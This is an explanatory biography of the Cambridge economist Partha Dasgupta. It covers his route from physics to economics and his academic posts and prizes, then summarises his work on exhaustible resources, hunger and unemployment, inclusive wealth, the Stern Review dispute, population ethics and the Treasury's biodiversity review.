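# Partha Dasgupta: the career and work of a Cambridge economist

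## How did Partha Dasgupta become an economist, and what posts and honours followed?

Sir Partha Dasgupta, born in Dhaka on 17 November 1942, is the Frank Ramsey Professor Emeritus of Economics at the University of Cambridge. He has written on poverty, population, natural resources and what the living owe later generations. The UK Treasury published his *The Economics of Biodiversity: The Dasgupta Review* in 2021. From 2014 to 2022 he chaired the management committee of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre that studies human extinction and the collapse of civilisation.

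Most of this work is welfare economics, which judges which policies and outcomes are better for people, and by what standard. Two of its ideas recur throughout Dasgupta's career. An externality is an effect of one person's action on others that the person does not pay for or get paid for. For example, a family that clears a patch of shared hillside for timber may send silt down to its neighbours. Optimum saving is the question of how much a society should invest for later generations instead of consuming now. Both ideas apply to the use of nature, because people who exhaust a fishery or a forest leave less for those not yet born, who cannot charge them for the loss.

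### From physics to economics

Dasgupta's father, Amiya Dasgupta, was professor of economics at Benares Hindu University in Varanasi. Dasgupta discussed scholarship with him as he would with a close friend, but did not set out to become an economist himself. The fullest account of his early years is a filmed interview from 2010, which the anthropologist Alan Macfarlane (2011) published as *Partha Dasgupta*. Dasgupta revised the written summary himself, so it reflects how he wants those years to be described.

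In that account, the formative place is Rajghat, a liberal boarding school above the Ganges at Varanasi, associated with the spiritual thinker J. Krishnamurti. Dasgupta arrived in 1956 from a school in Lucknow that he had hated for its regimentation and canings. Lessons were in Hindi, which he read poorly, and for the first months his physics teacher wrote everything on the blackboard in both Hindi and English. Dasgupta credits his geography teacher, a Mr Vishwanathan, with the longest influence. Vishwanathan taught geography as analysis instead of a stock of facts, and Dasgupta told Macfarlane he was convinced that his interest in nature, and his part in creating ecological economics, grew out of those two years of classes. He called it a delayed response, since he left Rajghat at fifteen, in 1958, and did not take up economics for another seven years.

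Dasgupta took his first degree in physics at Hansraj College, Delhi, in 1962. He had no special fondness for the subject but chose it because good students in those days studied physics. That September he went to Trinity College, Cambridge, hoping to become a theoretical high-energy physicist. Cambridge drew its theoretical physicists from mathematics, so he studied mathematics and, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, completed the BA in 1965. He liked applied mathematics but says he had no gift for pure mathematics. Meanwhile, the Vietnam War, friends in the social sciences and Bertrand Russell's writings, which he had long known, were turning his attention to social questions.

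James Mirrlees, an economics Fellow at Trinity, turned that interest into a career. Both men belonged to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, and Mirrlees, who could see what Dasgupta cared about, encouraged him to move to economics. In 1965 Dasgupta enrolled for the Diploma, a conversion course for people from other subjects. After the examination in 1966, Mirrlees suggested a doctorate instead and made sure Trinity paid for it. Mirrlees had been a mathematician himself, and Dasgupta told Macfarlane that this made him the ideal supervisor in more than one sense. Dasgupta began the dissertation in October 1966 and submitted it in April 1968.

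### The thesis, and Ramsey's question

The dissertation started from a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, in which he asked how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey was a Cambridge mathematician, philosopher and economist who died in 1930, aged twenty-six. Saving means consuming less now, but the investment lets later generations consume more. Ramsey was a utilitarian and judged a savings plan by the total well-being it would bring over all generations. The best plan is then one that nobody can improve by moving a little consumption from one date to another. Productive investment is a reason to save more, because a small sacrifice now brings a large gain later. But if later generations will be richer anyway, an extra unit of consumption benefits them less than it would people today. The answer therefore depends on the economy one assumes, including whether human ingenuity can overcome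 environmental limits.

By the mid-1960s, economists were applying Ramsey's formulation to one model economy after another, which Dasgupta told Macfarlane was "the thing to do in those days". He did the same with a model that Soviet economists had built in the 1920s and that was popular on the left. The resulting paper was good enough to publish but not new because, unknown to him, several other economists were working on the same model.

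The last chapter was new in treating future population size as something people choose, where other economists working on optimum saving took it as given. Dasgupta asked what rate of saving and what size of population would be best together. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the economist James Meade, who later became Dasgupta's father-in-law, had posed the question in utilitarian terms without working out an answer. Dasgupta found that under classical utilitarianism the best population is very large, because each new person with a life worth living adds to total wellbeing, and the total can keep rising even as the extra numbers leave everyone with less.

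Within a few years Dasgupta had decided that Sidgwick and Meade were wrong to give the same weight to people who will exist whatever anyone decides and to people who will exist only if someone chooses to create them. He came to think that the second group should count for less, a view now called generation-relative utilitarianism, and he spent decades trying to justify it. He told Macfarlane that the problem had "dogged" him since his student days and that, with no training in philosophy, he had needed many attempts to state his answer properly.

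Dasgupta has described the chapter in two ways. In 2010 he presented it as a study of saving and population, with the embarrassingly large numbers as its main result. In a later University of Cambridge profile, written after the Treasury review, he stressed that his model economy depended on a bounded renewable asset, which he identified only in hindsight as the biosphere. He also stressed that the best policies in the model led to a finite population and a finite GDP (gross domestic product, the market value of what an economy produces in a year). The two descriptions are compatible, since a very large population can still be finite, but the second makes him look more like an environmental economist at that early stage of his career.

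The *Review of Economic Studies*, a leading journal, published the paper in 1969. By Dasgupta's account, it had no influence on later macroeconomics. Somewhat disheartened, he stopped working on population, consumption and the environment for about a decade, returning to them in his 1982 book *The Control of Resources*.

### London, Cambridge and Stanford

Trinity Hall, a Cambridge college, made Dasgupta a Research Fellow in 1968, and he spent parts of the next three years at Carnegie-Mellon University and the Delhi School of Economics. He became a lecturer at the London School of Economics in 1971, a reader in 1975 and a professor in 1978. His senior colleagues there included Amartya Sen, Terence Gorman and the conservative development economist Peter Bauer. He told Macfarlane that they disagreed about politics but seemed to agree on what counts as original work.

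He left London at the end of 1984 and took up a Cambridge professorship in January 1985, with a fellowship at St John's College. He moved partly for his children's schooling and partly because he had begun to need biologists for his research, and Cambridge had many while the LSE had none.

Dasgupta is scathing about the economics faculty he found in Cambridge in 1985, calling it, among other things, a "cesspool". As he tells it, Joan Robinson, Nicholas Kaldor and Richard Kahn, followers of John Maynard Keynes, had tried to keep out the mathematics and statistics that were transforming economics in the United States, and their successors appointed weak candidates who shared their disdain for these methods. Colleagues routinely outvoted the two other professors, Frank Hahn and Robin Matthews, who were the only members of the faculty elected to the British Academy. He argues that the faculty's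 quality, whether good or bad, would persist because the faculty board controlled who could vote in elections to the board. This is his side of the quarrel. His opponents held that economics has several schools of equal merit, a defence he dismisses.

In 1989 Dasgupta accepted a permanent offer from Stanford University. According to the University of Cambridge profile, the vice-chancellor, Michael McCrum, tore up his resignation letter in front of him and told him to take two years' leave instead. At Stanford, from 1989 to 1992, Dasgupta ran the university's Ethics in Society programme and held chairs in both economics and philosophy, which suited him because the problem he had worked on longest was partly ethical.

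After Dasgupta returned to Cambridge, his chair was renamed in 1994 after Frank Ramsey, whose saving problem he had worked on at the start of his career. He chaired the faculty from January 1997 to December 2001. He thought the faculty recovered slowly, helped by a government research assessment whose verdict alarmed the university authorities. He became emeritus in 2010.

### Building a field with Karl-Göran Mäler

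Dasgupta's search for scientists to learn from also led him to Stockholm, where Karl-Göran Mäler, a professor at the Stockholm School of Economics, directed the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics. Dasgupta chaired the institute's board from 1991 to 1996. He and Mäler brought leading ecologists and economists together to work on shared problems. The Tyler Prize's *Sir Partha S. Dasgupta* credits these collaborations with helping to inspire the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a study that more than 1,300 scientists began in 2000 under United Nations auspices. Dasgupta sat on the assessment's board.

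In an interview for the BBVA Foundation's *The Frontiers of Knowledge Award goes to Partha Dasgupta* (2024), Dasgupta said he "learned at their feet" when speaking of ecologists such as Edward Wilson, Paul Ehrlich and Simon Levin. He also explained how his thinking had shifted from nature's goods to nature's processes. Economists are used to the idea that when one material runs short, industry can find another, and for goods this has worked very well. Dasgupta thinks the idea fails for processes such as the water cycle because they depend on one another. He compared them to the processes of the human body, where nobody would offer to give up some digestion in return for faster running.

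Dasgupta told Macfarlane that development economists kept writing textbooks that described village life in Africa and the Indian subcontinent without connecting it to the local soils, forests and water on which villagers depend. He and Mäler decided to get round the textbooks by teaching the teachers. With money from the MacArthur Foundation, Dasgupta started courses for young economists in the subcontinent. The participants proposed a permanent network, and the two men helped to find funds for it. The South Asian Network for Development and Environmental Economics (SANDEE), based in Kathmandu, started at the end of the 1990s.

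Dasgupta also helped to establish the journal *Environment and Development Economics* at Cambridge University Press in 1996. It was meant to publish research on poverty and natural resources and to give scholars in developing countries a way to publish internationally, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sir Partha Dasgupta*. Submissions were still peer reviewed, but authors from poor countries received intellectual help with theirs.

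Dasgupta judged the training a success. But in 2010 he told Macfarlane that his work on poverty, population and the environment had been "a failure" because official development economists had taken no notice of it. This puzzled him, since he kept receiving honours.

### Honours

Dasgupta already had many honours. He had been president of the Royal Economic Society from 1998 to 2001 and of the European Economic Association in 1999, but he thought economists had ignored his work on nature and population. Most of the prizes that followed were for that work, and most came from environmental bodies.

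Queen Elizabeth II made him a Knight Bachelor in 2002 for "services to economics". In the same year he and Mäler shared the Volvo Environment Prize, worth about US$150,000. The prize's *2002 Laureate* cites their joint work on property rights, environmental protection and poverty, and their theory of how to tell whether an economy is developing sustainably. The prize had almost always gone to natural scientists, according to a remark in a University of Cambridge news item.

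Dasgupta won the Blue Planet Prize, worth 50 million yen, in 2015. The Asahi Glass Foundation's *2015 Blue Planet Prize* (2015) gives two main reasons for the award. He had joined development economics to environmental economics by studying rural poverty in places where local resources are deteriorating. He had also shown that economic progress should be measured by a nation's wealth, including natural assets as well as machines and skills, rather than by its GDP. A country can raise its GDP for years by mining its resources and degrading its land while its wealth falls.

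The committee for the 2016 Tyler Prize for Environmental Achievement cited earlier work: his research on optimum population, which began with the 1969 paper, and his research with Geoffrey Heal in the 1970s on using up non-renewable resources. On the Tyler Prize page, one of his nominators, Simon Levin, calls him "unquestionably" the most important environmental economist in the world among those committed to problems of poverty. Levin was a friend and collaborator who had taught Dasgupta ecology, as had Paul Ehrlich, who supported the nomination. Such prizes usually rely on nominations from colleagues, but this praise is therefore not an outside assessment of Dasgupta's influence.

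In November 2022, after the Treasury review, the UN Environment Programme named him a Champion of the Earth in its science and innovation category. *UN's highest environmental honour celebrates ecosystem restoration* (UNEP, 2022) attributes the award to the review's call to rethink humanity's relationship with nature before critical ecosystems reach tipping points. He was the first economist to receive the award, according to the BBVA Foundation.

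Weeks later, Dasgupta received the GBE, Knight Grand Cross of the Order of the British Empire, in the New Year Honours for 2023. The Gazette's *Order of the British Empire* (2022) gives the reason as "For services to Economics and to the Natural Environment", whereas his knighthood twenty years earlier had mentioned only economics. The government's longer statement, in the *New Year Honours List 2023* (2022), credits him with creating a framework that brings human capital (skilled people) and natural capital (assets such as forests and fisheries) into national accounts. That wording is generous to him, since he describes the research on wealth as joint work with Mäler and the American economist Kenneth Arrow.

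In February 2024 the BBVA Foundation gave him its Frontiers of Knowledge Award in economics, finance and management, worth 400,000 euros. The committee cited him for laying the foundations for defining and measuring sustainable development, with the social value of nature as a deciding element. Its chair, the Nobel laureate Eric Maskin, was another old friend and co-author. In his acceptance speech, Dasgupta (2024) said he had been trying for about four decades to bring nature into economic reasoning "bit by bit", and that progress had been slow because it meant rewriting every chapter of the subject.

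In December 2025, the International Economic Association named Dasgupta a Schumpeter-Haberler Distinguished Fellow. The association gives the title for outstanding contributions to economic science and significant influence on the discipline, according to *World-leading economist elected to international Fellowship for his 'significant' influence*, from St John's College, Cambridge. Fifteen years earlier, Dasgupta had told Macfarlane that his work on nature and population lacked influence on the discipline.

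## What do Dasgupta's main books argue?

### When can capital replace a resource that runs out?

In *Economic Theory and Exhaustible Resources* (1979), Dasgupta and the economist Geoffrey Heal applied Ramsey's question to an economy that depends partly on a non-renewable resource such as oil. They had worked out the core of the argument in a 1974 paper, *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*. People can burn the oil and invest part of the proceeds in machines and buildings. Whether later generations stay as well off depends on how easily the machines can replace the oil in production.

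Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, the economy can produce something with no oil at all, so running out need not be a disaster. If it is below one and technology does not improve, a barrel can yield only a limited amount of output however many machines people add. A finite stock of oil then yields a finite total of output, and consumption must eventually fall towards zero.

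The interesting case is an elasticity of one, where production always needs some oil but the amount needed can keep shrinking. Output is then K^a × R^b, where K is capital, R is yearly oil use, and a and b measure how strongly output responds to each. Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.1. Doubling the capital lets the economy produce the same output with an eighth of the oil. If people add the same amount of capital every year, oil use falls fast enough that the total used over all future years is finite. If a and b are equal, doubling the capital only halves the oil needed. Yearly use then falls roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the total eventually exceeds any finite stock. With a constant population, people can therefore sustain a steady level of consumption for ever only if a is greater than b.

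Even when a steady level of consumption is possible, the optimal plan may let consumption fall. On Ramsey's reasoning, consumption should grow only while the return on capital exceeds the rate of pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that gives future well-being less weight simply because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, the well-being of people living 300 years from now counts for about a twentieth of ours. As capital accumulates and the oil runs down, the return on capital falls towards zero, so it eventually drops below any positive rate of pure time preference. The planner then gains by moving consumption towards the present, and consumption declines. A lower positive rate delays the decline but does not prevent it.

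In this case the far future is poor because of an ethical choice, not geology. The result depends on assumptions that nobody can test directly, because no one has observed an economy that has nearly run out of an essential resource. Technical progress could also keep consumption from falling, and the 1974 paper includes a version in which a substitute arrives at an unknown date. Dasgupta's later contrast between nature's goods and its processes is partly a judgement that the elasticity is high for many minerals and low for something like the water cycle.

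### Why can hunger keep a person out of work?

*An Inquiry into Well-Being and Destitution* (1993) turns to people who do not have enough to eat now. It draws on a theory that Dasgupta had developed with the economist Debraj Ray. *Economics: A Very Short Introduction* (2007) introduces the subject more gently, for general readers, by comparing the lives of two girls, one in the American Midwest and one in rural Ethiopia.

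The theory starts from how food affects a person's capacity to work. Someone who eats very little uses most of that food to stay alive, and so can do almost no work. Eating somewhat more increases this capacity greatly, but beyond a certain point extra food adds little. Suppose, for example, that a labourer can dig 5 metres of ditch on $3 worth of food a day, 9 metres on $4 worth, and 10 metres on $5 worth.

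A landless labourer has to buy all this food out of wages. An employer gets the lowest cost per metre by paying him $4, or about 44 cents a metre. A neighbour with a small plot that yields $1 of food can accept $3, eat $4 worth and dig the same 9 metres at 33 cents a metre, so employers hire the neighbour first. If there is not enough work for everyone, the landless labourer cannot get hired by asking for less, because on a $3 wage he eats less, digs only 5 metres and costs 60 cents a metre. He stays unemployed, and without a wage he cannot buy the food that would make him worth hiring.

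In *Inequality, Malnutrition and Unemployment*, Dasgupta and Ray trace unemployment among landless labourers to malnutrition, which they trace in turn to the unequal ownership of assets. They deliberately exclude the usual explanation, too little spending in the economy as a whole. The labourers would gladly work at the going wage, but market forces do not tend to bring them into employment.

Dasgupta and Ray (1987) showed in *Inequality as a Determinant of Malnutrition and Unemployment* that some transfers of land or food can raise total output while reducing both unemployment and undernourishment. This policy conclusion is unusual because economists often expect redistribution to reduce output. It holds when the economy's total assets are neither very small nor very large. A very poor economy cannot feed everyone well enough to work however it divides its land, and a rich enough one has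 no such unemployment or undernourishment to reduce. Landowners can still lose from the transfer, so political conflict over it remains.

It is much less certain how much actual unemployment the theory explains. Shankar Subramanian and Angus Deaton (1996), using data from rural Maharashtra in India, estimated that the calories needed for a day's work cost less than 5% of a day's wage. At that price, a labourer with any work could soon eat enough to do more. Their estimate is evidence against the simple daily version of the trap, but weaker evidence against a slower version in which childhood hunger permanently weakens the adult. The model also takes land ownership as given. Hungry people have strong reasons to buy or sell land, and if their decisions gradually evened out ownership, the trap would disappear on its own.

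The 1993 book also connects destitution with the local environment. Poor villagers often rely on woodland, ponds and grazing land held in common. When these shrink, fetching fuel and water takes longer, and a household may want more children to help. Each household bears only part of the harm from its extra demands on the commons, so a reasonable choice for one family can make the whole village poorer in ways that national income statistics barely record.

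### Why measure wealth instead of GDP?

Dasgupta addressed that gap in the statistics in *Human Well-Being and the Natural Environment* (2001), which builds on his work with Mäler. The book treats forests, fisheries, soils and the atmosphere as natural capital, which are assets that yield services over time, as a factory does. Produced capital means buildings, machines and roads, and human capital means people's health and skills.

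To add these assets together, an economist needs a price for each. Dasgupta uses accounting prices because many of nature's services have no market price. A mangrove swamp, for example, may sell for the value of its timber although it also shelters fish and protects a town from storms. An asset's accounting price is what one more unit would add to social well-being, including its effects on people who pay nothing for it. Dasgupta had used such prices since *Guidelines for Project Evaluation* (1972), a United Nations manual on public investment that he wrote with Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin. Inclusive wealth is the value of all three kinds of capital at accounting prices.

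Suppose in one year a country builds factories and roads that add 30 to its produced capital, and trains workers, which adds 10 to its human capital. To do this, it clears forest and exhausts soil worth 50. Its inclusive wealth falls by 10 (30 + 10 − 50 = −10). GDP may well rise in the same year, because it includes the timber sales and construction work but subtracts nothing for the lost forest. If the population has also grown, wealth per head has fallen further.

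Dasgupta's case for wealth rests on a theorem that well-being across the generations rises if and only if comprehensive wealth per head, later called inclusive wealth per head, rises. He sketches the argument in *Nature's role in sustaining economic development* (2010). The theorem holds because today's assets determine what present and future people will be able to do, and accounting prices already include each asset's contribution to their well-being.

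Dasgupta and Mäler (2000), in *Net national product, wealth, and social well-being*, found that net national product (national income minus depreciation), properly defined, can help governments evaluate policies but cannot show whether a society is better off than it was ten years ago, or than its neighbour. They argued that one must compare wealth to find that out. Dasgupta (2014), in *Measuring the Wealth of Nations*, went further and argued that "economic growth" should mean growth in wealth, and "poverty" should mean low wealth rather than low income.

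A country can appear to be progressing by one measure and declining by another. Dasgupta and Mäler compared changes in wealth with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, health and education. Among the world's poorest regions, wealth per head had fallen where the index had improved over the previous decade and risen where the index had worsened. The comparison covered only a handful of regions and used rough estimates of natural capital, so it is better evidence that the two measures can disagree than of how any particular country was doing.

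Those rough estimates are the main difficulty with this approach. In the example above, an analyst who priced the lost nature 20% lower would find no change in wealth, and one who priced it 40% lower would report a gain of 10. Some ecologists also object to adding nature and machines together at all, because no number of roads can replace a stable climate. Dasgupta can reply that accounting prices allow for this, because the price of each remaining hectare of forest should rise steeply as the forest nears collapse. That is right in principle, but to set such a price, economists need to know roughly where the point of collapse lies, and often nobody knows this.

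### Why did Dasgupta object to the Stern Review?

Accounting prices also depend on how much weight future people's consumption gets. Economists usually set that weight with a formula that comes from Ramsey's 1928 paper:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which the weight given to future consumption falls in a public decision. Pure time preference is δ (delta), and g is the yearly growth of consumption per head. η (eta) measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if η is 1, a quarter as much if η is 2, and an eighth as much if η is 3. So there are two reasons to discount, impatience (δ) and the expectation that later people will be richer (ηg).

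Small differences in the discount rate matter a great deal over a century. If consumption grows by 1.3% a year and η is 1, a δ of 0.1% gives a discount rate of 1.4%. At that rate, climate damage of $100 a hundred years from now counts as about $25 today. With a δ of 3%, the same damage counts as about $1.50.

In October 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of the economics of climate change for the British government, which recommended strong, immediate cuts in emissions at a cost of about 1% of global GDP a year. William Nordhaus, who had studied the question for three decades, favoured controls that began gently and tightened over time. Dasgupta replied to Stern within days in *Accounting for well-being* (2006), arguing that the case for urgent action came less from new climate science than from the Review's values for δ, the rate at which future well-being is discounted,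 and η, the degree of aversion to inequality in consumption.

Dasgupta's evidence was the price that Stern and Nordhaus each put on the damage from one more ton of carbon. Stern's central figure was about $310, and Nordhaus's was $13. When Nordhaus ran his own model with Stern's δ of 0.1%, his figure rose to about $150, so the difference in δ accounts for a little under half of the gap. A slightly more alarming worst case then raised Nordhaus's figure to $400, which suggests that the climate assumptions mattered more than Dasgupta concluded.

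Dasgupta had no quarrel with Stern's δ, since he agreed that later generations should not count for less just because they come later. He thought the η of 1 "deeply unsatisfactory", because it shows little concern for inequality between rich and poor. To show where it leads, he imagined an economy in which investment earns 4% a year and there is no uncertainty. If there is also no technical progress, consumption grows only because people save, so g equals the share of income saved multiplied by r. Putting that into Ramsey's formula gives an optimal saving share of (r − δ)/(ηr). With δ at 0.1%, the results are:

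| η | Value of an extra pound to someone who consumes twice as much | Optimal saving share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one half | 97.5% |
| 2 | one quarter | about 49% |
| 3 | one eighth | 32.5% |

When Britain was saving about 15% of its GDP, Dasgupta called a rate of 97.5% "patently absurd", since the present generation would have to impoverish itself for far richer descendants. His objection is about what people ought to save. Smith's *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates* distinguishes it from the economist Martin Weitzman's objection that Stern's values do not match how people actually save.

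Stern and his defenders replied that the absurd result came from the imaginary economy. With technical progress, later generations grow richer even without large sacrifices on their behalf, and each extra machine earns less than the one before. In a standard model where capital earns a third of all income, technical progress raises incomes by 1.9% a year and no capital wears out, Stern's values imply saving about 32% of income. Raising η to 2 lowers this to 16%, close to what Britain saved. The economist Brad DeLong, whose defence of Stern is quoted in Econlib (2006), rejected the 97.5% example but partly agreed with Dasgupta that η was the key choice.

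The reply rebuts the 97.5% figure but does not answer Dasgupta's complaint that the Review had not tested other values of η. He did not claim that a higher η would justify doing less about the climate. It could justify spending either more or less than 1% of GDP, because it gives less weight to people's losses if they will be richer, but more weight to the chance that warming will leave them poor. *Debating Climate Economics*, a report that sides with Stern against his critics, argues that the Review, if anything, understates the urgency.

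Dasgupta later became less confident that the standard method could settle the matter at all. In *Discounting Climate Change* (2008), he showed that when uncertainty about the future is large enough, there may be no optimal policy, because the worst outcomes can weigh so heavily in the calculation that a larger sacrifice today always looks better than a smaller one. He reviewed several ways of repairing the method and found none entirely satisfactory.

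### How much should people who might never be born count?

The Stern dispute was about people whom both sides expected to exist. *Time and the Generations* (2019) returns to the question from Dasgupta's thesis, where the number of future people is itself a choice. Its main essay, "Birth and Death", begins with total utilitarianism, which is another name for the classical utilitarianism of the thesis. Under this theory, the best population can be a vast one whose members have lives that are only just good. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and thought it a reason to reject the theory.

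Dasgupta does not recoil from this conclusion. He argues that if zero marks the point at which a life stops being good, then any life above zero is good, and readers who recoil are probably imagining lives below it. He rejects total utilitarianism's viewpoint, which is that of an outsider judging populations before anyone existed. The people who actually decide whether to have children are already alive and have claims on one another, so generation-relative utilitarianism lets them give possible people less weight.

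In an invented example, a couple would each have a well-being of 10 with no children. If they share equally, everyone in the family would have 8.4 with one child and 6.8 with two. Under total utilitarianism, the family's well-being adds up to 20 with no children, 25.2 with one and 27.2 with two, so two children is best. If the couple give a possible child's well-being half weight, the sums are 20, 21 and 20.4, and one child is best. Dasgupta applied the same reasoning to a world with endless generations and a limited yearly flow of resources. *Birth and Death*, the working-paper version of the essay, reports that this leads to a smaller population and a higher standard of living than under total utilitarianism.

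This is in tension with his position on climate. In *Discounting Climate Change* he argued that a generation should not favour itself in public decisions, because such partiality belongs to private life. The two positions are consistent if having children counts as a private decision and the lower weight applies only to people whose existence is in question. Dasgupta (1997), in *Population, consumption and resources*, had already distinguished potential people from future people. But government policies also affect how many children are born, and in those cases the line between private and public is hard to draw.

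In *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996), the philosopher John Broome had found a deeper problem in an earlier version of the theory. He considers two parents with one child. If they have no more children, each parent has a well-being of 4 and the child has 5. If they have a second child and favour the first, the parents still have 4 each, the first child has 6 and the second has 1. If they treat both children equally, everyone has 4. Suppose a possible child's well-being counts for one fifth as much as an existing person's. From the present family's point of view, the totals are then 13, 14.2 and 12.8, so having a second child and neglecting it comes out best.

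Dasgupta's theory avoids this ugly result with a two-stage procedure. The parents first consider what would be best for the larger family once the second child exists and counts fully. Equal treatment wins by 16 to 15, which eliminates neglect. They then use their present weights to compare equal treatment with having no second child, and 13 beats 12.8. The advice is sensible, but Broome could not see what the present family's ranking meant if the family ought not to choose the option it ranks first. The advice also changes if the neglected child would be a different person from the equally treated one, for example because they would be conceived a month later. The two plans then create different families, so the first stage no longer eliminates neglect, and the procedure recommends neglect.

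Broome also questioned why possible people should count for less at all. Dasgupta compared them to outsiders, who have a weaker claim on a family than its members do. But unlike an outsider, a child who is never conceived does not exist and so cannot have even a weak claim.

In *Birth and Death*, Dasgupta responds to the charge that his theory is incoherent because it gives no single ranking of outcomes. He argues that this would be a fault only if someone had to rank them from no particular situation, and that in his theory it matters which situation people are judging from. This is a fair defence of having several rankings, but it leaves Broome's puzzles largely unanswered. Broome granted that each ranking was consistent. He asked what justified it, and why a family should sometimes defer to another family's ranking.

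The commentaries printed with the essay are friendlier. In *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, Maskin agrees that the living may favour themselves and that each generation should choose only the size of the next. But he objects that Dasgupta models each generation as taking the decisions of later ones as fixed. If people today had more children, their descendants would probably choose differently, and people today should allow for that.

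Maskin also points out that families, not generations, decide how many children to have, and that parents care more about their own children than about other people's. Each family would therefore give too little weight to the burden its children place on everyone else, and the population would end up larger than is optimal in Dasgupta's model.

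## What did the Dasgupta Review say, and what came of it?

Philip Hammond, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced a review of the economics of biodiversity in the Spring Statement of March 2019 and asked Dasgupta to lead it. Biodiversity is the variety of living things, from the genes within a species to whole ecosystems. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Centre contributes to the Dasgupta Review* (2021), no national finance ministry had previously authorised a full assessment of nature's economic importance. The centre's chair, Carl Folke, was one of the reviewers.

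Dasgupta's report was independent, but Kemi Badenoch, a junior Treasury minister, chaired the panel that advised him and later led the government's response. A letter from HM Treasury (2021) to a parliamentary committee confirms both roles.

Dasgupta finished the review in December 2020. The full version is about 600 pages long and the abridged one 99, and his Treasury team wrote a short summary. The Royal Society hosted the launch online on 2 February 2021. In *The Economics of Biodiversity*, an expanded version of his launch speech, Dasgupta (2021) accepted that economists could study urgent questions without considering nature after the Second World War, when absolute poverty was endemic in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But the world's yearly output grew 13-fold between 1950 and 2019, and Dasgupta thinks it is no longer safe to leave nature out.

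### An economy inside nature

Dasgupta's central claim is that the human economy is embedded in nature and so cannot outgrow what the biosphere as a whole can regenerate. He contrasts this with the view that the economy is external to nature, in which people take materials from the biosphere, turn them into goods and throw the waste back. On that view, particular materials may run short, but technical progress can in principle always make up for them. The model economies of his 1979 book with Heal belong to the external tradition.

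He calls the distinction "somewhat metaphysical", but it has practical consequences, mostly for nature's interdependent processes. He calls these maintenance and regulating services, and they include pollination, soil renewal and carbon storage. A warmer climate damages rainforests, for example, and damaged rainforests store less carbon, which warms the climate further.

He therefore criticises both sides of the dispute over the Stern Review. Nordhaus and Stern disagreed about the discount rate, but each attached a climate system to a standard model of economic growth and left out the rest of the biosphere. A government that follows such a model may try to solve climate change with clean energy alone. Solar panels reduce emissions, but mining the minerals for them usually breaks up forests.

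### The Impact Inequality

Dasgupta and his colleagues summarise the imbalance between the economy and the biosphere in one expression, which builds on a 1971 analysis by Paul Ehrlich and John Holdren:

Ny/α > G(S)

- N is the number of people.
- y is economic activity per person, for which Dasgupta uses GDP per head.
- α (alpha) is the efficiency with which people turn nature's goods and services into GDP. It also depends on how well they treat their waste.
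- S is the stock of the biosphere, meaning all its ecosystems valued at accounting prices.
- G is the amount the biosphere regenerates in a year, which depends on S.

The left side is humanity's yearly demand on nature, often called the ecological footprint. The right side is what nature can supply year after year.

Demand can exceed supply for a while by running down the stock. Suppose a lake holds 1,000 tonnes of fish and the stock grows by 10% a year. A fleet could take 100 tonnes a year indefinitely. If it takes 160 tonnes a year, it would need 1.6 such lakes to sustain its catch. The stock falls to 940 tonnes after one year and 874 after two, when it regenerates only 87 tonnes a year. At the start, a 37.5% cut in the catch would have stopped the decline. Two years later, the fleet needs a 45% cut, and if it never cuts, the fish run out in the eleventh year.

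The Review's short summary, HM Treasury's *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), estimates that 1.6 Earths would be needed to supply what humanity demands from nature. *Human Impact on the Biosphere*, a chapter in the 2024 Cambridge edition of the full Review, gives the figure as 1.7. To match what nature now supplies, demand would have to fall by about 38% on the lower figure or 41% on the higher one.

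Both figures come from a method in which Mathis Wackernagel and Bert Beyers add up the land and sea that people would need to meet their present demands sustainably, while leaving room for other species. They give more weight to more productive ecosystems, so a square metre of marsh counts as ten square metres of temperate forest because it captures ten times as much carbon. Dasgupta thinks 1.7 is almost certainly too low. But he admits that adding up the whole biosphere is "impossible", and that the function G(S) can be used to find where policy might act but not to determine the policy. The number of Earths is therefore better evidence that demand is too high than of how far it has to fall.

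If world GDP grows by 3% a year, closing a gap of 1.6 within ten years through efficiency alone would require people to get about 8% more GDP out of each unit of nature every year. Dasgupta did a similar calculation for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which countries aim to meet by 2030. He found that efficiency would have to grow four to five times as fast as in recent decades, which he thought extremely unlikely.

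He also calculated that if incomes in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, fell by half, demand would drop from 1.7 Earths to about 1.3. He concluded that high consumption in rich countries is a large part of the problem but that the number of people matters too. The calculation assumes that a country's footprint shrinks in proportion to its income. His own data from 136 countries suggest that footprints rise less than proportionately with income, in which case halving rich countries' incomes would reduce demand by even less. The same data also imply a conflict between equality and a smaller footprint, because sharing today's world income equally would increase humanity's total demand on nature.

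### What happened to the world's capital between 1992 and 2014?

The Impact Inequality describes a single moment. To show how the stock of natural capital had changed over time, Dasgupta used estimates by Shunsuke Managi and Pushpam Kumar, who tracked the wealth of 140 countries from 1992 to 2014. Worldwide, produced capital per head doubled and human capital per head rose by about 13%, while natural capital per head fell by nearly 40%. World population grew by about a third in those years, so the total stock of natural capital fell by roughly a fifth.

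Managi and Kumar had data only for minerals, fossil fuels, farmland, fisheries and forests, and they counted forests mainly for timber. The 40% is therefore an incomplete measure of damage to living nature, though people often quote it as one. They also used market prices, not the accounting prices that Dasgupta recommends. He infers from the missing services that the true decline was worse, which is plausible and supported by other evidence in the chapter. An intergovernmental assessment in 2019 found that 14 of 18 categories of nature's contributions to people had declined since the early 1970s. Species are dying out at an estimated 100 to 1,000 times the average rate of the past tens of millions of years, though the wide range shows how uncertain such estimates are.

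### What did Dasgupta recommend?

Dasgupta compares humanity to supermarket customers who take most of their shopping home without paying because the check-outs are so bad, and who live well until the shop goes bankrupt. In many cases, governments even pay people to take more from nature. HM Treasury conservatively estimates that subsidies that damage nature, such as those for energy and farming, total $4 trillion to $6 trillion a year. Dasgupta puts them at 5–7% of world GDP and describes them as a negative price for nature.

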